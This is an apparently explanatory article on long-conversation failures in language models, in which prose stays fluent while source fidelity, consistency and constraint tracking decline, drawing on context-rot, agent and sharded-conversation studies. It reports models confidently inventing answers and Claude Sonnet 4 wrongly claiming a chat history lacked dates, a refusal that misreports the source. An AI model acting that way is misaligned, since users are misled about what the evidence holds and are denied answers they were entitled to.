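# Fluent Prose and Declining Reasoning in Long Conversations with Language Models

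## What fluency and reasoning integrity mean, and how they can part

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use chat products built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for tasks that take many messages, like planning a purchase or revising a contract. Researchers who study these conversations have described failures in which the prose stays smooth and confident while the content goes wrong. The model may break a rule that the user set an hour earlier, misreport a document, or reason neatly from a wrong figure. How common this is, and whether the prose shows any sign of it, depends largely on how one defines "fluent", "reasoning" and "long".

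### Tokens, turns and context

Models read and write text as tokens, which can be characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the model. When researchers number turns, though, "turn 7" normally means the seventh user message and its reply.

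The context is all the text that the model receives when it writes a reply. In a chat, this is usually the whole conversation so far. OpenAI describes each request to its models as independent and stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one message to the next, so the surrounding software has to send the earlier messages again every time. At turn 30, the model therefore receives 29 earlier user messages, its own 29 replies with any mistakes they contain, and the new question.

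The context window is the maximum number of tokens that the context and the new reply can occupy together. *Context windows*, in Anthropic's Claude documentation, gives a limit of up to one million tokens and warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect it calls context rot. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, when a conversation nears the limit on a paid plan with code execution switched on, Claude summarizes earlier messages to make room. The model may then be working from a summary of messages that the user can still scroll back and read.

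### How researchers score fluency

Surface fluency is how grammatical, readable and well connected a text is, whether or not it is right. The obvious way to measure it is to have a reader rate it and ignore everything else. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, used a 1-to-5 scale with the instruction that "A factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly", and scored relevance separately. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, used a 0-to-4 scale and also told the grader to ignore factual content. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), a study of models that can listen and speak at once, gives its top mark to fluent, sensible English "even if unrelated to the user".

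The first two of these studies use a language model as the grader, and the scores depend on the grader. Anand and colleagues had one person, a co-author, rate 60 pairs of texts on the same criteria. That person's average ratings favored the same side as the model grader's in every comparison, but they showed a fluency gap of 0.86 points between chat-trained models and their raw predecessors, compared with 1.69 from the model grader.

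Modern text also scores near the top of these scales, which leaves little room for scores to rise. The three small open models that Xu and colleagues tested averaged between 3.60 and 3.81 out of 4 for fluency in every condition where nobody tried to steer their style.

Other measures of fluency need no human rater. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, with lower values for more predictable text. *ContextBench* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between human fluency ratings and cross-entropy, a closely related measure, over 80 passages. However, *LingGen* (2024) notes that repetitive or simplistic text can score well on perplexity while people rate it lower. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) uses a measure it calls stability, which is even further from the everyday sense of fluency. It compares the wording of several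 replies generated from the same context. Near-identical replies score high, even if the answer they share is wrong.

### How researchers check the reasoning

Reasoning integrity is a joint name for logical consistency, source fidelity and constraint tracking. They overlap in practice, but the checks differ.

A reply is logically consistent if it follows from what the conversation has established and does not contradict it. Software can test this exactly when a task has a formal structure. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) uses scheduling, seating and logic-grid puzzles, and a solver checks whether the model's answer and every condition stated so far can all hold at once. Any arrangement that satisfies the conditions counts as correct. The tests for ordinary language are looser. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement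 Learning* (2025) describes earlier work built on negation, symmetry and transitivity. Under transitivity, for example, a model that accepts that a desk costs more than a lamp, and the lamp more than a rug, should also accept that the desk costs more than the rug.

Şenol measures "logical coherence" with a popular automatic check that is much narrower than the name suggests. It splits a reply into steps and estimates how likely each step is to contradict its neighbour, so a reply that never contradicts itself gets full marks even if its conclusion is false. (The speech study uses "coherence" differently, for its fluency score.) Measures of fluency can also overlap with measures of reasoning. The fluency rubric of Anand and colleagues deducts marks for incoherence abrupt enough to make a reader lose track of the argument, so a glaring contradiction could lower both scores, though the errors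 that matter most here are less obvious.

Source fidelity means that a reply accurately reports what is in the documents or earlier messages. Checking it requires comparing each claim with the source, and a general quality score is a poor substitute. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of medical conversations that starts from real patients' questions, scores the answers at each turn from 0 to 100. GPT-5's average fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up, but these scores alone don't show whether an answer misquoted a source or was incomplete.

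Constraint tracking means following every rule still in force, however long ago the user stated it. *SEQUOR* (2026) scores this turn by turn for 50 turns. A test has to check the model's replies against the rules rather than ask the model what the rules are, because a model can restate them accurately and still break them. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) counts cases that it labels "knows-but-violates", in which the model restates the rules with at least 80 percent accuracy but its final proposal stretches or breaks one of them. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a similar split between recall and compliance in dialogues of up to 50 turns.

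### The chair that did not fit

An invented example shows how all of this can fail in one pleasant reply. A user furnishing a study sets a total limit of 900. Over the next few messages, the user buys a desk for 400 and a bookcase for 350, then pastes in a shop's price list and asks for a chair. The model recommends a suitable one listed at 200: "At 180, this chair is a lovely match for the desk. With the 700 you have already spent, your total comes to 880, which leaves you comfortably within your limit."

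The desk and bookcase cost 750 and the chair costs 200, for a total of 950. Quoting the chair at 180 is a failure of source fidelity. Adding 400 and 350 to get 700 is a failure of logical consistency, because the figure contradicts purchases already settled in the conversation. Recommending a chair that takes the user 50 over the limit is a failure of constraint tracking.

But the reply reads well because its errors are consistent with each other. 700 plus 180 is 880, which is under 900. A reader could find the fault only by going back to the price list and the two purchases. The wrong subtotal matters more than the wrong price. With the correct price, the wrong subtotal would still have given a total of exactly 900, and the chair would have seemed to fit. With the correct subtotal, the wrong price would have given 930, which is clearly over the limit.

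This reply would pass most of the measures above. It would get top marks on a fluency rubric, and a check for contradictions between neighbouring steps would find none. If asked about the limit, the model would correctly answer 900, because the error is in the running total that the limit applies to. Even sampling several new replies might not reveal the error, since they could all repeat a subtotal of 700 from an earlier message by the model. Şenol makes the general point that a model that has adopted a wrong state can reason from it coherently and repeatedly.

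The mistake then enters the context. Suppose the user next asks whether a lamp at 15 fits as well. The model can correctly add 15 to the latest total in the transcript, 880, to get 895 and say yes, even though the real figure is 965.

### Two curves

The general claim about long conversations has a weak form and a strong form. Both compare the average fluency score of replies at each turn, across many conversations, with the share of those replies that pass the checks on reasoning integrity. In both forms, the share that passes falls as the conversation goes on, while fluency stays level in the weak form and rises in the strong form. If fluency falls too, the worsening prose gives the user at least some warning.

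The fluency and integrity curves have to come from the same replies. A fluency result from one experiment and an accuracy result from another do not show a divergence, because the conversations may have had nothing in common. The fall in integrity also has to be caused by the conversation itself. Şenol points out that the questions may get harder over tens of turns, in which case the curve would fall because of them. A model that fails as often at turn 1 as at turn 50 is unreliable, but its reasoning is not declining.

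The strong form depends heavily on how fluency is measured. On a rubric where ordinary replies already score about 3.7 out of 4, a real rise would be hard to see. Perplexity and stability scores can more easily appear to improve, because they do so when replies become repetitive or alike, which few readers would call better writing.

### Three meanings of "long"

A conversation can be long because it has many tokens, many turns, or a lot of state, meaning facts and rules currently in force that later replies depend on. The furniture example can be lengthened in each of these ways separately. If the user pastes in a 300-page catalogue before asking about the chair, the conversation has many more tokens, but still only one question and three prices that matter. Forty short messages of small talk add many turns but very few tokens. If the user lists fifteen purchases, two refunds and a change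 to the limit in a single message, there is a lot of state, although the text might fit on half a page.

Many tokens, heavy state and many turns put different demands on a model. With many tokens, the model must find the relevant line among irrelevant ones. With heavy state, it must combine many items and notice which ones a later message has replaced. With many turns, unlike with a long document, the transcript is full of the model's own replies, any of which may be wrong. These problems also need different remedies. Cutting out the catalogue doesn't correct a wrong subtotal, and a model with a correct ledger of purchases still has a long catalogue to search.

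An experiment that varies one kind of length doesn't show the effects of the others, and most experiments vary two at once. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), the conversation opens with twelve facts or rules and then runs for up to 200 turns, each with 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text. At full length, that is about 107,000 to 213,000 tokens of filler by OpenAI's rule of thumb. Tokens and turns grow together while the state stays at twelve items, so a decline could not be due to growing state, but it would be unclear whether the filler or the turns had caused it. The logic puzzles in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* have only four to ten turns, and each turn adds one to three conditions, so turns and state grow together.

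Better controls can separate the effect of more turns from the effect of more demands. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* includes a condition in which the user only ever says "Continue.", which adds turns without adding demands. *SEQUOR* compares rules that arrive one after another with rules that arrive all at once, and models do worse when the rules arrive one after another. Their performance also declines, though less, when there is a single rule from the first turn onward. This suggests that growing state contributes to the decline but does not fully explain it, although turns and tokens still increase together in the single-rule case. Şenol acknowledges that his 100-turn experiment likewise does not separate the effects of the length of the history, the number of updates to the state and the build-up of earlier errors.

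### Masking, and simply not reacting

Scoring the chair reply 5 out of 5 on a fluency rubric is correct, because the rubric's instructions are to ignore truth. The score would be the same if the total were right, so the measure is not reacting to the fault. Masking is a stronger effect, in which fluency raises the overall verdict on a faulty reply. A grader who should have marked the reply down accepts it, or marks it down less, because it reads well.

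To test whether a fluency measure reacts to errors, one keeps the prose the same and changes the facts, here by comparing the reply that says 880 with an equally polished one that says 950 and advises against the chair. To test whether fluency masks errors, one keeps the error and changes the prose. If people or model graders are asked whether the advice is correct and rate the polished 880 reply above a clumsy reply with the same figure, fluency is masking the error. A flat fluency curve over a falling accuracy curve is evidence only that the measure does not react to errors, which does no harm unless someone treats the measure as a gauge of general quality.

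Combining marks into one score can also mask an error, even when the graders notice it. Xu and colleagues combine three marks, each out of 4, for the target concept, following the instruction and fluency. If correctness replaces the concept, and the chair reply gets 0 for correctness, 4 for following the instruction and 4 for fluency, its plain average is 2.67. The same error in clumsy prose, with a fluency mark of 1, averages 1.67, so the better prose adds a full point. Xu and colleagues instead use the harmonic mean, which pulls the total toward the lowest mark and gives both versions 0. This protection is only partial, because with a correctness mark of 1 the harmonic mean is 1.33 for the clumsy reply and 2 for the polished one.

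## Tests that lengthen the input and keep the task the same

The most direct way to test whether a longer input harms a model's answers is to ask the same question after a short input and after a long one. In the furniture example, that means asking about the chair with and without the 300-page catalogue. If the model answers correctly less often with the catalogue, over many such pairs, the extra text caused the decline.

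Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes two tests that show how hard it is to lengthen an input while keeping the task the same. In Graphwalks, an OpenAI test, the model gets a list of links between points and traces them outward from a starting point. A longer input means a bigger network and more tracing, so a lower score could reflect the length or the extra work. In Latent List, the model works out the result of a fixed number of operations on a list in the programming language Python. The amount of relevant work stays constant, but the kind of padding affects accuracy. Extra operations that cancel each other out lower accuracy more than print statements do, presumably because the model has to work out that they cancel.

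### From one planted sentence to eight similar poems

The best-known test of this kind is Needle in a Haystack, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long document of unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model a question about that sentence. By mid-2025 the leading models had near-perfect scores. But the question usually shares words with the hidden sentence, so a model can find the answer just by matching words.

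NoLiMa, a later test, removes the words shared by the question and the planted sentence. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the planted sentence states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Answering requires knowing that Kiasma is in Helsinki. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3 percent on short inputs to 69.7 percent at 32,000 tokens. According to Chroma, 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's pairs need outside knowledge, so the test measures that knowledge as well as the ability to find the relevant sentence. But GPT-4o's knowledge was the same at both lengths, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the drop.

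In multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), the planted items resemble each other. The input is a long conversation in which the user makes several nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem on the same topic. The model must then reproduce the fourth poem. Finding a poem is easy, but the model must also tell the eight apart and keep track of their order. A user who has revised a contract clause eight times and wants the fourth version back makes much the same request.

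Other tests require the model to combine facts. LongMemEval has questions about a stored chat history, and some of them need details from several sessions or a calculation with dates. AbsenceBench instead requires the model to notice that a piece of text is missing. Its creators suspect that this is hard because of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. They explain that a model can attend to text that is present but has nothing to attend to where text is missing (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2025).

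### Chroma's experiments of 2025

In July 2025, Chroma published a study of 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, which were then among the strongest available. Chroma makes retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages for a model to read, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause trouble, but its study is careful to keep the task the same. The planted-sentence tests used essays by the investor Paul Graham or scientific papers as padding, and tried eight input lengths with the planted sentence in 11 positions.

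One experiment varied how closely the needle resembled the question in meaning. Chroma wrote eight needles for each of two questions and measured the similarity with five models. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the weak matches than for the close ones. The weak matches were not too hard in themselves, since the better models could answer from them when the input was short. The needle's position made no notable difference.

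Another experiment added distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question. The question was about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the answer was to write every week. The distractors included the best advice from a college professor and the worst advice from the classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop in accuracy grew with the length of the input.

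The models also failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer. The GPT models had the highest rate of invented answers, often stated confidently. An accuracy score counts both as failures, but users can recognize only the first kind from the reply itself.

A refusal to answer can also mislead, because it can sound cautious while misreporting the source. Chroma tested models on LongMemEval with chat histories averaging about 113,000 tokens and with extracts of about 300 tokens that held only the relevant parts. Every model did much better with the extracts, and a reasoning mode raised scores at both lengths but did not close the gap. The Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they declined to answer. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied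 that the chat history did not include the dates, although it did.

Two results are harder to interpret. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the padding into random order, and Chroma has no explanation for this. If the effect is general, coherent text, which most conversations consist of, hurts performance more than jumbled text does. The other result comes from a test in which Chroma asked models to copy up to 10,000 repetitions of a word such as "apple" with a single "apples" somewhere among them. The reply grows along with the input, and each word the model writes becomes part of the context for the next.

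Every model's copies got worse with length. Models put the odd word in the wrong place, or kept repeating the common word until they hit their output limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced strings of meaningless syllables. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote repeatedly that it needed to chill out and might go to the beach. Chroma had turned reasoning off or down to the minimum, and people rarely need a model to copy the word "apple" 10,000 times, so the test is weak evidence of how often ordinary replies go wrong. It does show that models can become unreliable at even a trivial task as its length grows.

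### When the model can recite the evidence

A model given a longer input has to find the relevant part and then reason from it. Chroma's comparison of full histories with short extracts changes both steps at once. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate them. It split short problems into evidence and a question, then put padding between the two. The problems included school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming, and adding up three numbers from a list of 50.

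In one run, the researchers asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. In another, they asked it to solve the problem. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly when padding brought the input to 30,000 tokens. It recited them about as well without padding, but the padding reduced its accuracy on the same problems by 24.2 percent.

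To rule out distraction by the content of the padding, Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces. One example is a very easy problem in which x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. Without padding, the model answers 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it writes a grammatical explanation in neatly numbered steps but contradicts itself. It correctly writes in step 2 that x2 equals 100, then concludes in step 5 that it can't find x3 because it doesn't have the value of x2.

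Du and colleagues then masked the padding so that the model ignored it in its calculations. The padding now only increased the distance between the evidence and the question in the position numbers that models use to track word order. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 97 to 47 percent on the three-number sums and from 86.1 to 66.5 percent on school mathematics. Mistral-7B, another small open model, fell from 66 to 32 percent on the sums. Du and colleagues connect these drops with earlier work on position biases that models learn in training. Distance can't be the whole explanation, though, because accuracy also fell when they put the spaces before the evidence and left the evidence right next to the question.

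Among the larger models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got the sums right every time, even with 30,000 spaces. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on the multiple-choice questions, while Gemini's mathematics score rose. Claude reportedly lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, but two of the four Claude rows in the table are identical, which looks like a copying error, so it would be unwise to rely on the Claude figures. Du and colleagues did not test recitation in these larger models, partly because the models sometimes refused to recite, so the finding about perfect retrieval is based on only two small open models.

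The model recited the evidence in one run and solved the problem in another, so the experiment shows that it could find the evidence when asked, but not whether it used the evidence properly while solving. Du and colleagues also had the model recite the evidence first and then answer from the recitation alone, in a fresh, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays as padding, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 percent, not far below the 70.6 percent it scored without padding. For GPT-4o, on questions about a set of documents, the same method raised accuracy by at most 4 points. These results don't identify exactly what goes wrong in the long input, but they show that much of the lost ability comes back when the input is short again.

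### Agents with more to read

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as email or a database. It has to decide what to read because it does not get all its evidence at once. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) adapts 15 agent tasks so that the instructions stay fixed while the amount of material available to the agent grows. In one task, the agent collects the dates of final exams from a university's course pages and emails, then enters them in a spreadsheet. The researchers can add courses, announcements and irrelevant messages, and they measure the amount of material by the number of tokens an agent would have to read to see all of it. A script checks whether the finished spreadsheet is right.

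The table gives the percentage of tasks that five of the seven models completed, by the amount of information in the surroundings.

| Model | Context window | 8K tokens | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
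| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

These falls are much steeper than those Du and colleagues saw in large models, but several things contribute to them. When the text outgrew a model's context window, the software cut off the oldest part, which hurt Claude and DeepSeek in the longest conditions. This truncation can hardly be the main cause, since Gemini 3 Flash's score still fell from 64.0 to 17.3 percent with a window about four times the size of the largest amount of surrounding material. Beyond about 96,000 tokens, the number of tool calls also levelled off for most models while the amount of material kept growing, so some agents failed because they never read what they needed.

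The workload grows too, because more courses mean more exams to enter and more chances for the agent to make a mistake. *LOCA-bench* keeps the instructions the same, but it shares this weakness with Graphwalks. Its results are good evidence that agents of early 2026 became unreliable in large, cluttered surroundings, but weaker evidence that a longer context makes a model reason worse.

Zeng and colleagues also read the agents' records and found failures that were rare in short runs. Agents forgot earlier instructions and subtly altered facts when writing their results. A user is likely to miss an error such as a slightly wrong exam date in a tidy spreadsheet.

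### Where the newest models stand

All the models in these experiments are now old, and the newest models do far better on at least one kind of task. The usual test is the version of MRCR with eight similar items. The blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) called it the most stringent long-context retrieval test in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent at one million tokens. According to CodingFleet, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1 percent on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 83.1 percent on inputs of 64,000 to 128,000.

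In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave scores for much longer inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's earlier model, scored 91.5 percent between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 73.8 percent between 512,000 and one million. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent and 96.3 percent over the same ranges. Willison said that OpenAI "may have vanquished" a long-standing challenge. That seems fair for this task, since Astra did better at up to a million tokens than GPT-5.5 did at an eighth of that length.

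These are the model's best scores across all settings for how long it reasons, so someone using a quicker setting may get worse results. This part of OpenAI's table has no scores for Claude or Gemini models, so it doesn't allow a direct comparison between developers. OpenAI has since replaced the model with the versions presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

How much of the 2025 decline remains therefore depends on the task. Finding one planted sentence was close to solved before Chroma began its tests. Telling similar items apart was a serious weakness as recently as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the weakness has nearly disappeared in GPT-6 Astra. The MRCR scores are limited evidence about reasoning from scattered facts, because models in the experiments of Du and colleagues could recite the evidence perfectly and still get the answer wrong. The larger models in those experiments declined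 little, which is a reason for optimism about their successors. The agent results are the main reason for doubt. Any substantial decline that remains in the best models is probably in tasks where the model must choose what to read and combine many items, and the MRCR scores would not show it.

Truncation, at least, should matter less now. The GPT-5.6 models accept up to 1.05 million tokens, according to the research group Epoch AI, about as many as Claude. OpenAI acknowledges that when a session exceeds that limit, each summary of the older messages can leave out details, such as why an attempted repair failed. In OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can instead keep notes and search the earlier text.

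### What padding leaves out

Most conversations are much shorter than these inputs. A chat with 30 turns, each with 50 words from the user and 300 in the reply, has 10,500 words, or about 14,000 tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb. Small open models lost accuracy at that length. But if one of the best current models loses track of the budget in such a chat, the cause is probably the content of the messages rather than the number of tokens.

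Padding also contains none of the model's own earlier mistakes. It doesn't reveal the task a piece at a time, as the user does in a sharded conversation, and it sets no rules for later replies. An early description of "context rot" on Willison's blog concerned something closer to real use, in which models poisoned their own context and quality fell fastest when the history was full of distractions and dead ends. The chat histories in LongMemEval look more like conversations, but the model being tested reads them as a finished record, so its own replies don't affect what it reads later. An agent's earlier actions do affect its later input, which makes *LOCA-bench* more realistic in this respect, although its workload changes.

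These experiments also don't measure fluency. Chroma checked whether answers were correct and how closely copies matched the original, Du and colleagues measured accuracy, and Zeng and colleagues checked the finished work. The results therefore show how task performance changes as the input grows, but not how fluency changes. The individual examples are mixed. The prose stayed fluent when the model contradicted itself about x2 and when Claude Sonnet 4 denied that the dates were there, but not when Gemini 2.5 Pro produced strings of syllables that no reader would have mistaken for a copy of the text.

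## The same task given at once and over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) varied how many messages the user took to explain a task, rather than padding the input. They kept most conversations under 8,000 tokens. The paper first appeared in 2025 and won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, according to the web page for its code, Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026). Several other teams have reused its tasks.

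### Cutting a task into pieces

The researchers started with tasks from existing tests that a user could state in one message. In one school mathematics problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150 percent. The question is how much profit he made. A language model split each task into single pieces of information and reworded each piece as a chat message. The researchers call these pieces shards, and a conversation that reveals them one at a time is a sharded conversation. In the sharded version of Josh's problem, the user first says that a friend has sold his home and asks about the profit, then gives the price, the repairs and the rise in value in separate messages.

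The first piece always states the goal, and the others have to make sense in any order. To check that no information was lost, the researchers put all the pieces into one message, both in order and shuffled. They dropped any task where this cut the score by more than a fifth, then reviewed the rest by hand.

For four of the six types of task, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It saw the whole task and the conversation so far, and each turn it revealed at most one piece of the task, choosing the one that fit best. If the tested model asked what the repairs had cost, for example, the simulated user could answer. Nobody told the tested model that more information was coming. Whenever a reply contained a complete answer, software extracted and scored it. The conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out, and the best attempt counted. This scoring favors the sharded conversations,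 because a model that gets the whole task at once has only one attempt.

The tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, giving commands to other software, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables, and summarizing sets of documents with citations. There were 90 to 120 tasks of each type. The researchers ran 15 models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each task in each of three conditions. The model got either the original task in one message, all the pieces in one message, or one piece per turn. This came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations and cost about $5,000.

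### Mean, aptitude and unreliability

Each run gets a score S from 0 to 100. For N runs of the same task, Laban and colleagues compute three numbers:

- Mean score: P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- Aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- Unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Suppose a model summarizes the same documents in ten sharded conversations and scores 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90 and 90. Its mean is 60. Its aptitude is the 90th percentile, which is 90, and its unreliability is the gap between that and the 10th percentile of 20, which is 70. If the same model gets everything in one message and scores 80 twice, 90 six times and 100 twice, its mean is 90, its aptitude 100 and its unreliability 20. Spreading the task over several turns therefore lowers its mean by 30 points but its aptitude by only 10.

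These measures are cruder for code, database queries, software commands and mathematics, where each run scores either 0 or 100. A task that the model solves in two runs out of ten and one that it solves in eight both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. High aptitude on these tasks therefore means only that the model still solves them some of the time.

### A 39 percent drop

Every model did worse on every type of task when the pieces came one at a time. On average, the models scored 39 percent lower than on the original task. When they got all the pieces in one message, they kept 95.1 percent of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The table gives mean scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the experiment.

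| Task | Original task | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Software commands | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all the models, aptitude fell by 16 percent while unreliability rose by 112 percent. In sharded conversations, scores at the 90th and 10th percentiles for the same task were about 50 points apart. The models could usually still do the task, but their success in a given conversation depended much more on chance. A user who has only one conversation can't tell from a confident answer whether it came from one of the better runs.

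Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, did not help much. At temperature zero, where models mostly pick the most likely next token, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 when it got the original task in one message, but about 30 in sharded conversations. Laban and colleagues explain that a one-token difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. Extra reasoning before each reply did not help either, since performance dropped about as much for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, as for the others.

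### How an early guess becomes a wrong answer

One of the software tasks shows how this can happen. The user asks for a 35-minute playlist, then for songs by Taylor Swift, then for some by Maroon 5. The user doesn't ask for 20 minutes of Taylor Swift until the fourth message, and asks for the remaining 15 minutes to be Maroon 5 in the fifth. After the second message, a model could already write a valid command that plays Taylor Swift for 35 minutes. It must later discard that number to get the final answer right. If it keeps its first command and adds Maroon 5, the playlist will be too long.

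Laban and colleagues found signs in the transcripts that models tend to fill in missing details with assumptions, offer a complete answer too soon, and then build on that answer even when the user's next message contradicts it. In the code and mathematics tasks, conversations scored an average of 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.

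That comparison can't prove that early answers cause the failures. Models may answer early on some kinds of tasks and wait on others, and a later first answer draws on more information. The stopping rule could also distort the comparison. If the researchers counted only the turns that took place, a correct first answer would always fall in the last fifth, because it ends the conversation.

The summaries give more direct evidence that models used the conversation unevenly. In the eighth-turn summaries, 20 percent of citations were to documents from that turn, 13 percent to documents from the first, and only 8 percent each to documents from the second and third. A summary could read well and still neglect much of what the user had supplied between the first and last turns.

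### Do longer answers count as more polish?

The code, database queries, captions and summaries also tended to get longer with each new attempt, and the last attempts were typically 20 to 300 percent longer than answers to the same tasks given in a single message. Correct answers were longer too. Python programs averaged 850 characters in sharded conversations, compared with 668 for the original tasks, and database queries averaged 129, compared with 113. Laban and colleagues call this answer bloat and suggest that old assumptions stay in the answer as new requirements accumulate.

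The growth in length doesn't show that fluency increased, so it doesn't support the strong form of the claim, that fluency rises as reasoning declines. Most programmers would prefer the shorter of two programs that do the same thing, and nobody in this experiment rated how well the summaries or captions read. Length could still help mask the decline in reasoning, since graders may mistake a longer answer for a more thorough one. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models and found that model judges still prefer longer answers, though less than they used to.

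In these conversations, longer replies tended to go with worse results. For each model and task, the researchers sorted the ten runs by average reply length. The shortest fifth scored 40.7 on average and the longest fifth 35.6. The exception was software commands, where the runs with the shortest replies scored worst.

### Newer models still lose ground

Laban's team later repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average loss of 33 percent, with some models losing only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks.

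*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested five models on 627 of the original tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores were lower on the sharded versions than on the complete ones by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest on the complete tasks, but Luna lost less in conversation. The team also edited the models' earlier replies to see whether those replies contributed to the loss.

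These gaps are absolute differences, so they can't be compared directly with the 39 percent, which is a relative loss. GPT-4o allows a fairer comparison because it appears in both experiments. Its gap, calculated from its scores, was about 0.28 in the original experiment and is 0.193 here. Since the model is the same, much of the apparent improvement must come from the setup. Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero, capped the length of replies and scored only the final answer. Within their experiment, Luna's gap is 29 percent smaller than GPT-4o's, which is better evidence of real progress.

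Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found a larger drop that same month. They adapted 414 of the original tasks and scored only the final reply. Across eight models, accuracy fell from 91.7 percent when the task was given in a single message to 55.4 percent when it was given one piece per turn. The table shows three of the newer models, with single-message accuracy first.

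| Model | Mathematics | Python functions | Database queries | Software commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 → 77 | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 → 65 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 56 | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |

The results are clearly best on code, where Luna and DeepSeek lost only 3 points, perhaps because developers have worked so hard on coding assistants. The database results look odd because five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks, and models this different rarely agree so closely. Something in the dialogues or the scoring may be holding them at the same level. If so, the overall average makes the models look worse than they are.

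Luna's average loss in this table is about 30 points, roughly twice what Li and colleagues measured. Some of the difference comes from the captions and summaries, which Chen and colleagues left out and where scores have less room to fall. A loss remains in all the experiments, but its size varies. Queen and Zou, who cover models up to September 2026, also list trouble with multi-turn instructions among the effects that have weakened but still exist.

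### Questions that need several documents

Answering a multi-hop question requires finding one fact in order to look up another. For instance, to identify a show created by the actor who voices Glenn Quagmire, one first has to find out who the actor is. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, turned 750 such questions into sharded conversations and tested ten models with seven kinds of retrieval software. Including runs without retrieval, they simulated 1.5 million conversations.

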